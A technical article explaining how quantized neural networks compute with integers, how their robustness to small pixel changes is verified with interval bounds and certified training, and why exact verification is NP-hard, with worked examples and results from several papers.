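# Complete robustness verification of quantized neural networks on GPUs and what it costs

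## What a quantized network computes and what it means to verify it

A quantized neural network computes with small integers, typically 8 bits wide, instead of the 32-bit floating-point numbers an ordinary network uses. Integer arithmetic needs less memory, energy and chip area, so manufacturers run quantized networks on phones, embedded devices and cars. As with other image classifiers, an attacker can often change the network's answer by slightly altering each pixel of a picture. Verifying the network at a picture means either proving that no alteration up to a given size changes the answer or producing one that does. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) presented the first program to do this for networks of more than one bit. The program ran on a CPU and often needed hours per picture. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation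 for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) moved the whole search to a GPU.

### One layer, step by step

A network is a chain of layers, and every neuron in a layer does the same three things to the integers it receives. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, write them as follows, for a neuron with inputs x₁, …, xₙ, integer weights w₁, …, wₙ and an integer bias b:

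s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b

t = ⌊s / 2ᵏ⌋

y = max(0, min(2ᴺ − 1, t))

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down to a whole number, and k and N are constants that do not depend on the input.

The weighted sum s needs a much wider register than the inputs. A product of two 8-bit numbers can fill 16 bits, and summing 784 such products, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image, can add ten more. *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (Jacob, Kligys and colleagues, 2017) describes the scheme behind Google's TensorFlow Lite, which uses a 32-bit register. The division then brings the sum back to the scale of the next layer's inputs. Because the divisor is a power of two, the hardware can divide by shifting the bits to the right and dropping those that fall off the end. Finally, clipping forces the result into the range that the output can hold.

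Suppose a neuron has inputs 3 and 5, weights 2 and −1, bias 4, a divisor of 2 and an output range of 0 to 15. The sum is 2·3 − 1·5 + 4 = 5. Dividing by 2 gives 2.5, which rounds down to 2. This is within the range, so the output is 2. If the second input rises from 5 to 6, the sum falls to 4 and the output is still 2. If it falls to 4 instead, the sum is 6 and the output is 3. Small changes in the input either leave the output unchanged or change it by a whole unit. This stepwise behaviour distinguishes a quantized network from a real-valued one, which is the same kind of network treated as if it computed with exact real numbers.

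### Scales and zero points

Deployed networks usually follow a slightly more general scheme. PyTorch, a popular framework for building neural networks, stores a real number x as the integer

q = clip(round(x / S) + Z, q_min, q_max)

and reads q back as S(q − Z). The scale S is the real-valued distance between neighbouring integers, and the zero point Z is the integer that stands for 0. With S = 0.5 and Z = 10, for instance, the number 1.3 becomes 3 + 10 = 13, which reads back as 1.5. The formula is the one in PyTorch's *Source code for torchao.quantization.quant_primitives*; torchao is the library to which, according to PyTorch's *Quantization* (2019), a page last revised in May 2026, all of the framework's quantization work is moving. Most of the library's low-precision formats still use this mapping, as PyTorch's *Quantization Overview* (2026) notes, although lookup tables are a common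 alternative below 4 bits.

The mapping goes back to Jacob and colleagues, who also worked out what it does to a layer. Leaving out the bias, and before rounding and clipping, an output integer is

q_out = Z_out + M · Σ (q_w − Z_w)(q_x − Z_x), with M = S_w S_x / S_out,

where w marks the weights and x the inputs. Plain fixed-point arithmetic with F bits after the binary point is the special case in which every zero point is 0 and every scale is 2⁻ᶠ. The multiplier M then shrinks to 2⁻ᶠ as well, and the layer is back to a shift by F bits. With other scales M need not be a power of two, and a verifier that only knows shifts would be checking a different network. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, present theirs as the first formal method to model the scheme of PyTorch and TensorFlow precisely.

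Even then, the order of rounding and adding the zero point matters, but only for ties. Huang and colleagues add the zero point before rounding, whereas PyTorch's code adds it afterwards. Users noticed the same discrepancy between PyTorch's code and its documentation in *Quantization method diff between fake quant and true quant*, a thread on PyTorch's forum. With x / S = 2.5 and Z = 1, the code rounds 2.5 to the even neighbour 2 and returns 3, while the other order rounds 3.5 and returns 4. A one-unit difference in one number can be enough to change the winning class.

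### Robustness at an input

A classifier has one output per class and chooses the class with the largest output. Let x be an image whose pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and let the radius ε be the largest amount by which each pixel may change. The allowed inputs are all the images x′ whose i-th pixel is a whole number between max(0, xᵢ − ε) and min(255, xᵢ + ε). These images form a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each pixel. For example, if ε = 4, a pixel of value 2 may take the values 0 to 6, since pixel values can't be negative. The network is robust at x if it assigns every image in the box the same class as x.

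Papers differ on whether a change of exactly ε is allowed. Giacobbe et al. and Huang et al. allow it. The formula in Lechner et al. allows only changes strictly smaller than ε. For whole-number pixels and ε = 1, that would leave only the original image and make every network robust. Their algorithm nevertheless starts from the full box x − ε to x + ε, so its "robust" verdicts also cover changes of exactly ε. In what follows, a change of exactly ε counts as allowed.

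Ties between classes also need a rule, because small integer scores are often equal. Suppose the neuron above gives the score of class A, and class B always scores 1. At the input (3, 5), A scores 2 and wins. The box of radius 1 around this input holds nine inputs, and A's score drops to 1 at two of them, (2, 5) and (2, 6). Lechner and colleagues give a tie to the class with the lowest index, so the network is robust at (3, 5) if A has the lower index and not robust if B does. Giacobbe and colleagues only require that no other score exceed that of the original class, so under their condition the network is robust either way.

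### What a verifier can answer

A counterexample is an allowed input that the network puts in a different class; with B first in the list, (2, 5) is one. A verifier is sound if its "robust" verdicts are always true. By that standard a program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound, if not of much use. A sound verifier is complete if, given enough time, it either proves robustness or finds a counterexample. Trying all nine inputs in the example is a complete method. For a 784-pixel image it is hopeless: even at ε = 1 each pixel can take at least two values, which makes more than 10²³⁵ images. (Huang and colleagues use a weaker definition, under which a complete verifier must recognise every robust case but need not exhibit a counterexample in the others.)

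An incomplete verifier is sound but may return "unknown" however long it runs. Suppose one class scores v + 2 and another v + 1, where v can be anything from 0 to 5. A verifier that compares only the ranges, 2 to 7 and 1 to 6, returns "unknown" because they overlap, even though the first class always scores higher. A method that searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradient, and declares the network robust if it finds none, is not sound. Giacobbe and colleagues compared such a search with their exact results on a 7-bit network and found that it had missed the attack on 1.6% of the images.

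A complete verifier is only guaranteed to give an answer eventually, so every experiment also needs a time limit for each input. Lechner and colleagues set it at 20 seconds, Giacobbe and colleagues at 16 hours. An input is undecided if the verifier neither proves robustness nor finds a counterexample within the limit. On MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits, Lechner and colleagues left 3.47% of the test images undecided at ε = 4.

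Papers usually report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. For the same network and radius it was 95.6%. The remaining images, slightly under 1%, are those the network misclassifies or for which the verifier found a counterexample. Correctness is part of the measure because a network can be robust at an image it misclassifies, by giving the same wrong answer everywhere in the box.

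### Why a proof about the real-valued network does not carry over

Verification tools for real-valued networks are older and handle larger networks, but their proofs may not hold once the network is quantized. Henzinger and colleagues point out that the same weights define a different function under each kind of arithmetic, so a proof about one function does not establish the result for another. For example, if two classes score 2.9 and 2.0, rounding both down to integers produces a tie. Later layers can also amplify rounding errors from earlier ones.

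Giacobbe and colleagues built a tiny network to show how badly quantization can distort outputs. It has one input and two outputs. The bottom output equals the input, and the top output is the same for every input. To compute the top output, the network starts with 1/2, multiplies by 3/2, subtracts the result from 1, multiplies by 3/2 again and finally multiplies by 8. In exact arithmetic, the four results are 3/4, 1/4, 3/8 and 3, and three bits after the binary point are enough to represent them all. With two bits, 3/8 is rounded down to 1/4 and the final score is 2. With one bit, the first product is rounded down from 3/4 to 1/2, the subtraction gives 1/2 instead of 1/4, the next product is also rounded down from 3/4 to 1/2, and the final score is 4.

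| Bits after the point | Top output | Input 3/2, radius 1 | Input 9/2, radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | robust | not robust |
| 2 | 2 | not robust | robust |
| 3 | 3 | robust | not robust |
| exact arithmetic | 3 | robust | not robust |

At the input 3/2 the top class wins in every version. The allowed inputs reach up to 5/2, which exceeds a top score of 2 but not one of 3 or 4, so only the two-bit network has a counterexample. Around 9/2, where the bottom class wins, the pattern is reversed. Robustness is therefore not monotonic in the number of bits, and adding a bit can make a network robust or stop it from being robust. A counterexample for one network may also not be one for another: 7/2 is a counterexample for the one-bit network, where it is below the top score of 4, but not for the three-bit network, where it exceeds the top score of 3. Rounding to the nearest value instead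 of cutting digits off does not avoid the problem, since the result still moves up and down as bits are added: 5/16 becomes 1/2, 1/4 and 3/8 with one, two and three bits.

To see how often this happens outside a hand-built example, Giacobbe and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier with 890 neurons in floating point, then quantized it to total widths of 6 to 10 bits, keeping the input pixels at 8 bits. They took the first 300 test images, with ε = 1 for 200 of them and ε = 2 for the other 100, and checked every quantized version with their own complete verifier, which uses a logic solver. They checked the real-valued network with Reluplex, a complete verifier for such networks. At least one check timed out on 56 images, which left 244 for the comparison.

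| Total bits | Robust only before quantization | Robust only after quantization | Accuracy after quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.0% | 3.3% | 73.4% |
| 7 | 6.6% | 1.6% | 91.8% |
| 8 | 2.9% | 0.4% | 92.2% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 94.3% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 95.5% |

The 25% in the first row overstates the effect on robustness itself. The paper's percentages only add up if an image that the network misclassifies without any perturbation counts as not robust, and the 6-bit network misclassifies more than a quarter of the unperturbed images. On that reading, at least 52 of the 61 images behind the 25% are ordinary misclassifications. The bottom row is probably better evidence. The 10-bit network is slightly more accurate than the real-valued one (95.5% against 94.7%), yet the two verdicts still disagree on one image in each direction. A disagreement on one image in 244 hardly matters for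 a rough estimate of robustness, but it matters for a proof, because the user can't tell from the real-valued result which image is affected.

For images where both networks were vulnerable, the real-valued network's counterexample failed on the quantized network in 10% of cases at 8 bits and 20% at 10 bits. There were only about 20 such images at each bit width, so the percentages represent only two and four failures.

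The trained classifier's robustness was not monotonic in bit width either. Some images were robust at 7 bits but vulnerable to attack at 9 and 10, while others were vulnerable at 7 bits but robust at 8. The first preprint of the paper (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2019) shows an altered digit that the floating-point network classifies as 0, the 9-bit network as 5, the 8-bit network as 0 and the 7-bit network as 5. A verdict therefore holds for only one bit width, and a developer who moves a verified network from 8 bits to 10 has to verify it again.

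## Bounding the outputs with integer intervals, and training a network for it

A box contains too many images to try them all, but calculating a range that contains every possible output takes little computation. If the ranges of the classes are far enough apart, the network is robust and the verifier can stop. The usual way to get such ranges is interval bound propagation, which passes the lower and upper limits of the box through the network one layer at a time. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues used it to train provably robust real-valued networks in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018). Lechner and colleagues adapted it to integer layers.

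### Passing a box through one layer

Suppose the j-th input of a neuron lies between a lower limit lⱼ and an upper limit uⱼ. The centre and half-width of this interval are

μⱼ = (lⱼ + uⱼ) / 2 and rⱼ = (uⱼ − lⱼ) / 2.

Any value in the interval is then μⱼ + dⱼ, for some dⱼ between −rⱼ and rⱼ. Putting this into the weighted sum splits it into a fixed part and a part that varies:

s = (w₁μ₁ + … + wₙμₙ + b) + (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ)

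The second part is largest when each dⱼ has the same sign as its weight and is as big as possible, which gives |w₁|r₁ + … + |wₙ|rₙ. Reversing all the signs gives the smallest value, which is the negative of this. So the sum s has its own centre and half-width,

μ = w₁μ₁ + … + wₙμₙ + b and r = |w₁|r₁ + … + |wₙ|rₙ,

and lies between μ − r and μ + r. Both ends occur at corners of the box, so no narrower interval would be correct for this sum. The ends are also whole numbers, even where some of the centres are halves, because the corners have whole-number coordinates.

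The neuron still has to divide, round down and clip. All three steps are monotone, meaning that a larger number going in never produces a smaller one coming out. Every sum between μ − r and μ + r therefore gives an output between the outputs for the two ends, and it is enough to apply the steps to the ends:

l = max(0, min(2ᴺ − 1, ⌊(μ − r) / 2ᵏ⌋))

u = max(0, min(2ᴺ − 1, ⌊(μ + r) / 2ᵏ⌋))

The neuron from the previous section has weights 2 and −1, bias 4 and divisor 2. At the input (3, 5) with ε = 1, the centre of the sum is 5 and its half-width is 2·1 + 1·1 = 3, so the sum lies between 2 and 8. Halving and rounding down gives bounds of 1 and 4, which are the lowest and highest outputs among the nine inputs in the box.

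The next layer takes these intervals as its own box, and the argument repeats until the last layer. The final intervals contain every output the network can produce on the original box. Lechner and colleagues allow any monotone activation function, including quantized versions of the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent. If a function rises and then falls, its largest output might lie between the two ends of the interval, and the method would miss it. The method still works with PyTorch's scales and zero points, because subtracting the zero points only shifts the weights and inputs, the multiplier M is positive, and rounding to the nearest whole number is monotone.

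Bounding a whole layer takes two matrix multiplications, one of the centres by the weight matrix and one of the half-widths by the matrix of absolute weights. An ordinary forward pass needs one multiplication per layer, so computing the bounds takes about as much computation as two forward passes. Gowal and colleagues note that working directly with the lower and upper limits would take four multiplications, since a negative weight turns an upper limit into a lower one. They use centres and half-widths for the weighted sums and switch back to limits for the activation functions. These are all standard operations on a GPU, which can bound many boxes at once.

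### The robustness test, and an example it can't settle

Let c be the class that the network assigns to the original image. The network is robust on the box if the lower limit of c's score is greater than the upper limit of every other score:

l_c > u_j for every class j other than c.

If the test fails, the verifier returns "unknown". In the example above, class A scores between 1 and 4 and class B always scores 1. The test fails because A's lowest score is not greater than B's score, although the network is robust if A wins ties. A verifier could accept equality for the classes that lose ties to c, but most failures have another cause.

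Let the input x be a whole number from 4 to 7. Two hidden neurons, with outputs h₁ and h₂, both compute ⌊x/2⌋. The score of the first class is h₁ + 1, and the score of the second is h₂.

| x | h₁ | h₂ | First score | Second score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Interval bounds | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 2 to 3 | 0 to 2 |

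The first class always wins by 1, but the interval for the margin goes down to 0, so the test is inconclusive. The 0 comes from combining h₁ = 2 with h₂ = 3, which no value of x produces. Each interval describes one neuron by itself and doesn't capture how h₁ and h₂ vary together. Accepting ties would let this box pass, but not a slightly larger one. If x may go up to 9, the first class's score lies between 3 and 5 and the second's between 2 and 4, so the lower end of the margin falls to −1.

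In a real network, thousands of neurons depend on the same pixels, but each layer adds up the half-widths as if all its inputs could be at their worst ends at once. Gowal and colleagues concede that the bounds can be quite weak for a general network. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) finds that interval bounds ultimately fail to certify anything useful on ordinarily trained networks.

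One repair, used by Gowal and colleagues, is to fold the subtraction of two classes' scores into the last layer and bound the margin directly. If the last layer only computes weighted sums, this adds almost no computation, because the margin is also a weighted sum of the last hidden neurons, and its weights are the differences between the two classes' weights. In the previous section's example, where the scores are v + 2 and v + 1, the v cancels and the margin is exactly 1. Folding doesn't help with h₁ and h₂, however, because they are separate neurons and the relation between them is lost before the last layer.

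If the output layer also rounds, folding needs care because rounding can turn a small positive margin into a tie. A margin of at least one output unit prevents this, since the rounded scores then also differ by at least one, unless clipping sets both to the same limit.

### Bounds that keep neurons together

Other methods store each neuron as a formula instead of two numbers. In a zonotope, for instance, each neuron is a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns that lie between −1 and 1. When a later layer subtracts one neuron from another, the terms they share cancel. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) explains that such formulas can prove properties that intervals can't, but take far more computation and memory to store and combine. The paper's program reduces these demands considerably. It ran DeepPoly, a widely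 used method that bounds each neuron by linear functions of other neurons, on an image network with 13.6 million neurons. The largest network that any earlier implementation in the comparison completed had about 968,000.

Weighted sums fit into these formulas exactly, but rounding and clipping don't, because neither is linear. The verifier has to replace each with a linear relaxation, which bounds the function between two straight lines.

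For rounding to the nearest whole number, Huang and colleagues use the fact that it moves a number t by at most 0.5:

t − 0.5 ≤ round(t) ≤ t + 0.5

Rounding down has the same band, shifted down by 0.5. In the example, x is a whole number, so halving it and rounding down removes either 0 or 1/2. We can therefore write h₁ = x/2 − e₁ and h₂ = x/2 − e₂, where e₁ and e₂ lie between 0 and 1/2. The margin becomes

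(x/2 − e₁ + 1) − (x/2 − e₂) = 1 − e₁ + e₂,

which is at least 1/2. The x has cancelled, so this proves robustness for a box of any width, as long as no clipping occurs.

For clipping, Huang and colleagues use two copies of the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. With a range of 0 to 15,

clip(t) = 15 − ReLU(15 − ReLU(t)).

The inner ReLU enforces the lower limit and the outer one the upper limit. For t = 20, the inner ReLU gives 20, the outer one turns 15 − 20 = −5 into 0, and the result is 15 − 0 = 15. For t = 7 the result is 15 − 8 = 7, and for t = −3 it is 15 − 15 = 0. This form is useful because researchers have spent years refining relaxations of ReLU. If t lies between −2 and 2, for example, ReLU(t) lies between t/2 and t/2 + 1. Huang and colleagues added both constructions to Marabou, an existing verifier, and use the bounds either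 to prove robustness outright or to simplify the remaining exact problem.

Relaxing the two operations one after the other loses some precision. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) treats them as a single function and chooses the narrowest band that contains it. It distinguishes six cases, depending on whether the neuron's input range lies below, inside or above the clipping limits or crosses one or both of them. Suppose the input t lies between −3.5 and 3.2 and the clipping range starts at 0. The band then runs from t/2 − 0.25 to t/2 + 1.75, a height of 2 units. Relaxing the rounding first and then applying a standard ReLU relaxation gives a band about 2.4 units high. The joint treatment also adds one new unknown per neuron instead of two.

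### Why linear relaxations suit step functions less well

Lechner and colleagues argue that linear relaxations are less suited to quantized networks because the networks' outputs are piecewise constant. They don't test this, but the example probably shows what they mean. Multiplying both hidden neurons by 4 makes the scores 4h₁ + 1 and 4h₂. The true margin is still always 1, but the formula now gives 1 − 4e₁ + 4e₂, which can be anything from −1 to 3, so the relaxation fails too. It treats every rounding error as an independent unknown, although e₁ and e₂ are equal because both neurons round the same number. The intervals give an even wider range for the margin, from −3 to 5 on the original box.

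Narrowing the box helps a ReLU network more than a quantized one. Once the input of a ReLU is certain to be positive, the function is a sloped straight line, which a linear formula represents exactly and an interval doesn't. The pieces of a step function are flat, so an interval represents them exactly. If x is 4 or 5, ⌊x/2⌋ is 2, and the interval gives exactly 2, while the band by itself gives 1.5 to 2.5. If a neuron's input can be any real number in a range that crosses a step, the band has to be at least one unit high, however short the range is. Debbas and colleagues avoid the first problem by handling constant outputs separately, but a single band can't avoid the second.

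It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Debbas and colleagues bounded the difference between the outputs of the original and quantized networks, rather than checking robustness. They tested ten networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. At a radius of 6/256, the average width of their tighter bounds fell from 5.1 with 6 bits to 3.7 with 10 bits, so coarse rounding did loosen them. At 19/256, the number of bits changed the widths by less than 0.3%, so most of the looseness there must have come from something other than the size of the rounding steps.

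The same experiment shows what the extra precision costs:

| Method | Average time | Average width of the bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain zonotopes | 0.002 s | 361.1 |
| Zonotopes with extra linear constraints | 0.382 s | 230.0 |
| Symbolic bounds of an earlier tool, QEBVerif | 0.564 s | 145.3 |

At the smallest radius, 3/256, the constrained zonotopes were narrower than QEBVerif's bounds, with an average width of 1.4 against 8.5, which reverses the order in the overall averages. The experiment didn't include plain intervals, so it doesn't show whether a verifier that must bound thousands of small boxes would do better with a few good bounds or many crude ones.

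### Training the network to fit the bounds

One can train a network on which crude bounds work well instead of improving the bounds. Gowal and colleagues did this for real-valued networks. For each training image, they computed the worst scores that the intervals allow, with the correct class at its lower limit and all others at their upper limits. They trained on a mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss at these worst scores. Training began with the ordinary loss alone and, in their best settings, ended with the two losses weighted equally. Meanwhile, ε grew slowly from 0 to its target.

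The networks adapted to the bounds better than most people had expected. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the best earlier method left 78.22% of test images without a proof of correct classification for changes of up to 8 pixel steps. Training with interval bounds reduced this to 67.96%. Interval bounds are still used in training, and all recent state-of-the-art methods rely on them, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026). *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) attributes the success of the loosest bounds to their relative smoothness and continuity, which make them easier to optimise.

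Rounding also makes a quantized network hard to train. Training adjusts each weight using the gradient, which measures how much the loss changes when the weight changes slightly. If a neuron's value before rounding is 2.7, raising it to 2.8 still gives 2 after rounding down, so the loss doesn't change. The gradient is therefore 0 almost everywhere and doesn't show which way to move the weights.

The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator. The network rounds as usual when computing its outputs, but the gradient calculation treats rounding as if it had slope 1. Lechner and colleagues apply this to the lower and upper limits of every neuron, and also to the weights and biases, which training keeps as real numbers and rounds at each step. The assumed slope is wrong, and *StableQAT* (2026) describes the mismatch as a source of biased and unstable updates, especially at very low bit widths.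 But the mismatch affects only the direction in which the weights move. The limits themselves come from the rounded computation, so proofs based on them remain valid even if bad gradients produce a poor network.

The loss of Lechner and colleagues comes straight from the robustness test. For a training image of class c, it is

L = sum of (u_j − l_c) over all other classes j with u_j ≥ l_c.

Each wrong class whose upper limit reaches the correct class's lower limit adds the size of the overlap to the loss. In the example with x from 4 to 9, the first class has a lower limit of 3 and the second an upper limit of 4, so the loss is 1. When there are no such overlaps, the loss is 0. Unlike Gowal and colleagues, Lechner and colleagues have no separate loss term for accuracy on the unchanged image. A network that passes the interval test for the correct class also classifies the original image correctly,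 but nothing in the training preserves accuracy on images for which the network cannot pass the test.

They trained their networks with 8-bit weights and activations in all layers. The first 5,000 training steps were ordinary training without intervals. Then ε grew linearly from 0 to 4 pixel steps over a run of 5 million training steps on a single GPU. Starting at the full radius would be difficult because the half-widths add up from layer to layer and would soon fill the whole output range in an untrained network. They also folded in the last layer, as described above. The procedure worked well on the greyscale images of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

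### The failure on CIFAR-10

It did not do so on CIFAR-10. Lechner and colleagues trained a network of three convolutional and two fully connected layers using three settings of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step.

| Weight decay | Accuracy on unchanged images | Certified, ε = 1 | Certified, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 30.0% | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| 0.00005 | 39.6% | 34.1% | 20.6% |
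| 0.00001 | 83.1% | 0% | 0% |

The user can choose between a network that classifies most images correctly but is never certified and one that is certified for about a fifth of the images but gets most images wrong. Larger networks also ended up accurate but without certificates.

Lechner and colleagues give two explanations for the results in the table. The more convincing one is that many neurons had bounds outside the 8-bit range during the interval calculation, and clipping moved those bounds to the two ends of the range. The same neurons were well inside the range on ordinary images. Their other explanation is the conflict between accuracy and robustness, which is real but doesn't explain the abrupt drop to 0% at ε = 1.

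Suppose a neuron has a range of 0 to 255, and its limits before clipping are −300 and 700, which clipping turns into 0 and 255. If a change in the weights narrows the limits to −250 and 600, the clipped limits are still 0 and 255. The loss stays the same and the gradient is 0, so training can't favor the narrower limits. The straight-through estimator doesn't help, since it bypasses rounding but not clipping. In a real-valued ReLU network, the lower limit would also stay at 0, but the upper limit would fall from 700 to 600, so the gradient would not be 0.

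This probably also explains the effect of weight decay. Smaller weights give smaller half-widths, so fewer neurons reach the ends of the range and more of them keep learning, but the network also becomes somewhat worse at telling the classes apart. Lechner and colleagues suggest adapting the range to the interval limits instead of the ordinary values, or changing the weight decay during training.

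### Certified training of quantized networks since 2025

The clearest progress is in Xu and Singh (2025), *Compression Aware Certified Training*, which presents a method called CACTUS. For each batch of images, CACTUS searches for a small change to the weights that makes the loss as large as possible, then trains the network to do well despite that change. It doesn't simulate rounding during training. Rounding a weight to a grid moves it by at most half a grid step, so a search that allows changes of that size includes the rounded network. However, the search follows gradients and may miss the worst change.

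CACTUS also uses SABR, a newer loss from real-valued training. SABR first finds an attack on the image and then computes interval bounds for a small box around that attack instead of the full box. This keeps the intervals narrow, but they don't cover every allowed input, so a separate verifier has to certify the network after training.

Xu and Singh compared this with SABR alone and with their own reproduction of Lechner and colleagues' method, all on the same seven-layer network. These are the CIFAR-10 results after quantization to 8-bit integers.

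| Method | Clean, ε = 2 | Certified, ε = 2 | Clean, ε = 8 | Certified, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABR | 68.28% | 17.86% | 42.18% | 1.12% |
| Lechner and colleagues, reproduced | 64.47% | 56.90% | 32.57% | 20.75% |
| CACTUS | 71.24% | 58.33% | 49.38% | 28.81% |

Before quantization, SABR certified 62.83% of the images at ε = 2 and 35.13% at ε = 8, more than either of the other methods. Quantization removed almost all of its certified accuracy at ε = 8, so good certified training for real numbers is not enough. CACTUS beats the older integer method by 17 points of accuracy and 8 points of certified accuracy at ε = 8, but by only 1.4 points of certified accuracy at ε = 2. The 1.4-point gain may be mostly noise, since repeated runs in Xu and Singh's pruning experiments typically differed by about one point.

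The result depends heavily on the limit on weight changes. The 8-bit network reached the 28.81% in the table with a limit of 0.25, which Xu and Singh chose, but only 16.72% with a limit of 0.1 and 15.89% with a limit of 1. Training took 365 minutes, compared with 312 for the reproduced method.

It is less clear what the certificates cover. Xu and Singh's theorem deals with the rounding of weights, not with the rounding and clipping of activations after each layer. They certified the networks with αβ-CROWN, a verifier developed for real-valued networks, and don't describe how it would account for integer activations. If it didn't, the percentages apply to networks that have rounded weights but otherwise compute with real numbers. The previous section showed that a proof about such a network may not hold for the integer network.

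This might also be why the reproduced method looks so much better than the original. Lechner and colleagues certified at most 34.1% of the CIFAR-10 images at ε = 1, while the reproduction certified 56.90% at ε = 2. The different network and training settings could also be responsible. I would not take the 56.90% as evidence that the problem of clipped neurons is solved.

*Certifiably Quantisation-Robust training and inference of Neural Networks*, a 2025 conference paper, bounds the largest possible difference between a network and any of its quantized versions up to a given coarseness. It then uses interval bounds in training to make that difference small. The guarantee covers a whole family of quantized networks at once, but only on a fixed set of images, and it does not account for an attacker who changes the pixels.

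For real-valued networks, the most successful training losses now combine interval bounds with actual attacks, and a single parameter sets the balance between them. De Palma adds a teacher, a network trained only to resist attacks, and trains the certified network to imitate the teacher's internal features. This improves the trade-off between accuracy and certified robustness, and the student gets far more certificates than its teacher. De Palma's experiments use ReLU networks, whose activations have no upper limit. Neither these experiments nor Xu and Singh's test a range that adapts to the interval limits, which Lechner and colleagues proposed as a remedy for the neurons that stop learning.

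## Why an exact answer is harder than a bound

Interval bounds usually fail on some images, however well the network is trained. The verifier then has to check whether the box contains a counterexample, which can take far longer. Computing the bounds takes about two forward passes regardless of the box's size, while trying every image in the box takes one pass per image.

For an MNIST image with 784 pixels and ε = 4, each pixel can take up to nine values, so the box holds up to 9⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10⁷⁴⁸. A fully black pixel can't get darker, so it has only five allowed values, 0 to 4. If every pixel is fully black or fully white, the count falls to 5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵⁴⁸. Most of an MNIST image is black background, so the true number is usually closer to the lower figure.

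No serious verifier tries them all, but there are strong reasons to think that every method must do an exponential amount of work on some networks.

### Finding a counterexample

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work grows with the length of the problem's description, which here consists of the network's weights and the limits of the box. Interval bound propagation runs in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.

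Deciding whether a box contains a counterexample is such a problem. The certificate is the counterexample, which takes 784 bytes for an MNIST image. Checking it requires comparing each pixel with its limits and running the network once. This is called a guess-and-check argument because anyone who could guess the right image would solve the problem quickly. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) uses it for quantized networks.

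The argument takes more care for real-valued networks, because a real number can have infinitely many digits. Sälzer and Lange (2022) point out in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that the original proof for ReLU networks overlooked this. They repair the proof by guessing which linear piece each neuron is on, instead of guessing the input. A ReLU has two pieces, one flat and one sloped. Once every piece is fixed, the whole network is a linear function, and a linear program can check whether any allowed input fits the guess. A linear program is a set of linear inequalities in real-valued unknowns, which a computer can solve in polynomial time.

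A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem in NP. The usual way to prove the hardness is to translate a problem already known to be NP-complete into the new one. For neural networks that problem is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause in a list true. Each clause joins three variables or negated variables with "or". Sälzer and Lange give this example:

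(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃)

Their networks accept any real number as an input, so they need extra neurons to rule out values between 0 and 1. An integer network doesn't. Take an image of four black pixels, x₀ to x₃, with ε = 1. Each pixel may then be 0 or 1, which we can read as false or true. One neuron per clause outputs 1 if its clause is false and 0 if it is true:

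v₁ = max(0, 1 − x₀ − x₁ − x₂)

v₂ = max(0, x₀ − x₁ + x₂ − 1)

v₃ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

Let class A score 2(v₁ + v₂ + v₃), and let class B always score 1. B wins exactly when all three clauses are true. On the black image the first clause is false, so A wins by 2 to 1. Raising x₂ to 1 makes all three clauses true and drops A's score to 0, so (0, 0, 1, 0) is a counterexample.

The same recipe works for any list of clauses, and all the weights fit into 8 bits. If setting every variable to false makes all the clauses true, the problem is already solved. Otherwise the network has a counterexample exactly when the clauses have a solution, so a fast complete verifier would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT, and most researchers believe none exists. A stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is that the time to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially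 with the number of variables; *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives the precise statement. Since the recipe uses one pixel per variable, the conjecture implies that the worst-case time of a complete verifier grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

The problem is hard even for shallow networks or simple weights. Sälzer and Lange prove that it stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and one output, and also when every weight and bias is zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number. The hardness doesn't depend on carefully tuned weights either. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) adds a little random noise to every weight and bias of a real-valued network. Even then, no exact verifier runs in polynomial time on average for every starting network, unless randomized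 algorithms can solve all NP problems in polynomial time.

All of these results concern the worst case. Soltanalian explicitly does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and interval-trained networks are designed to be easy to verify. A verifier can decide almost every test image in seconds but take years on one of the others.

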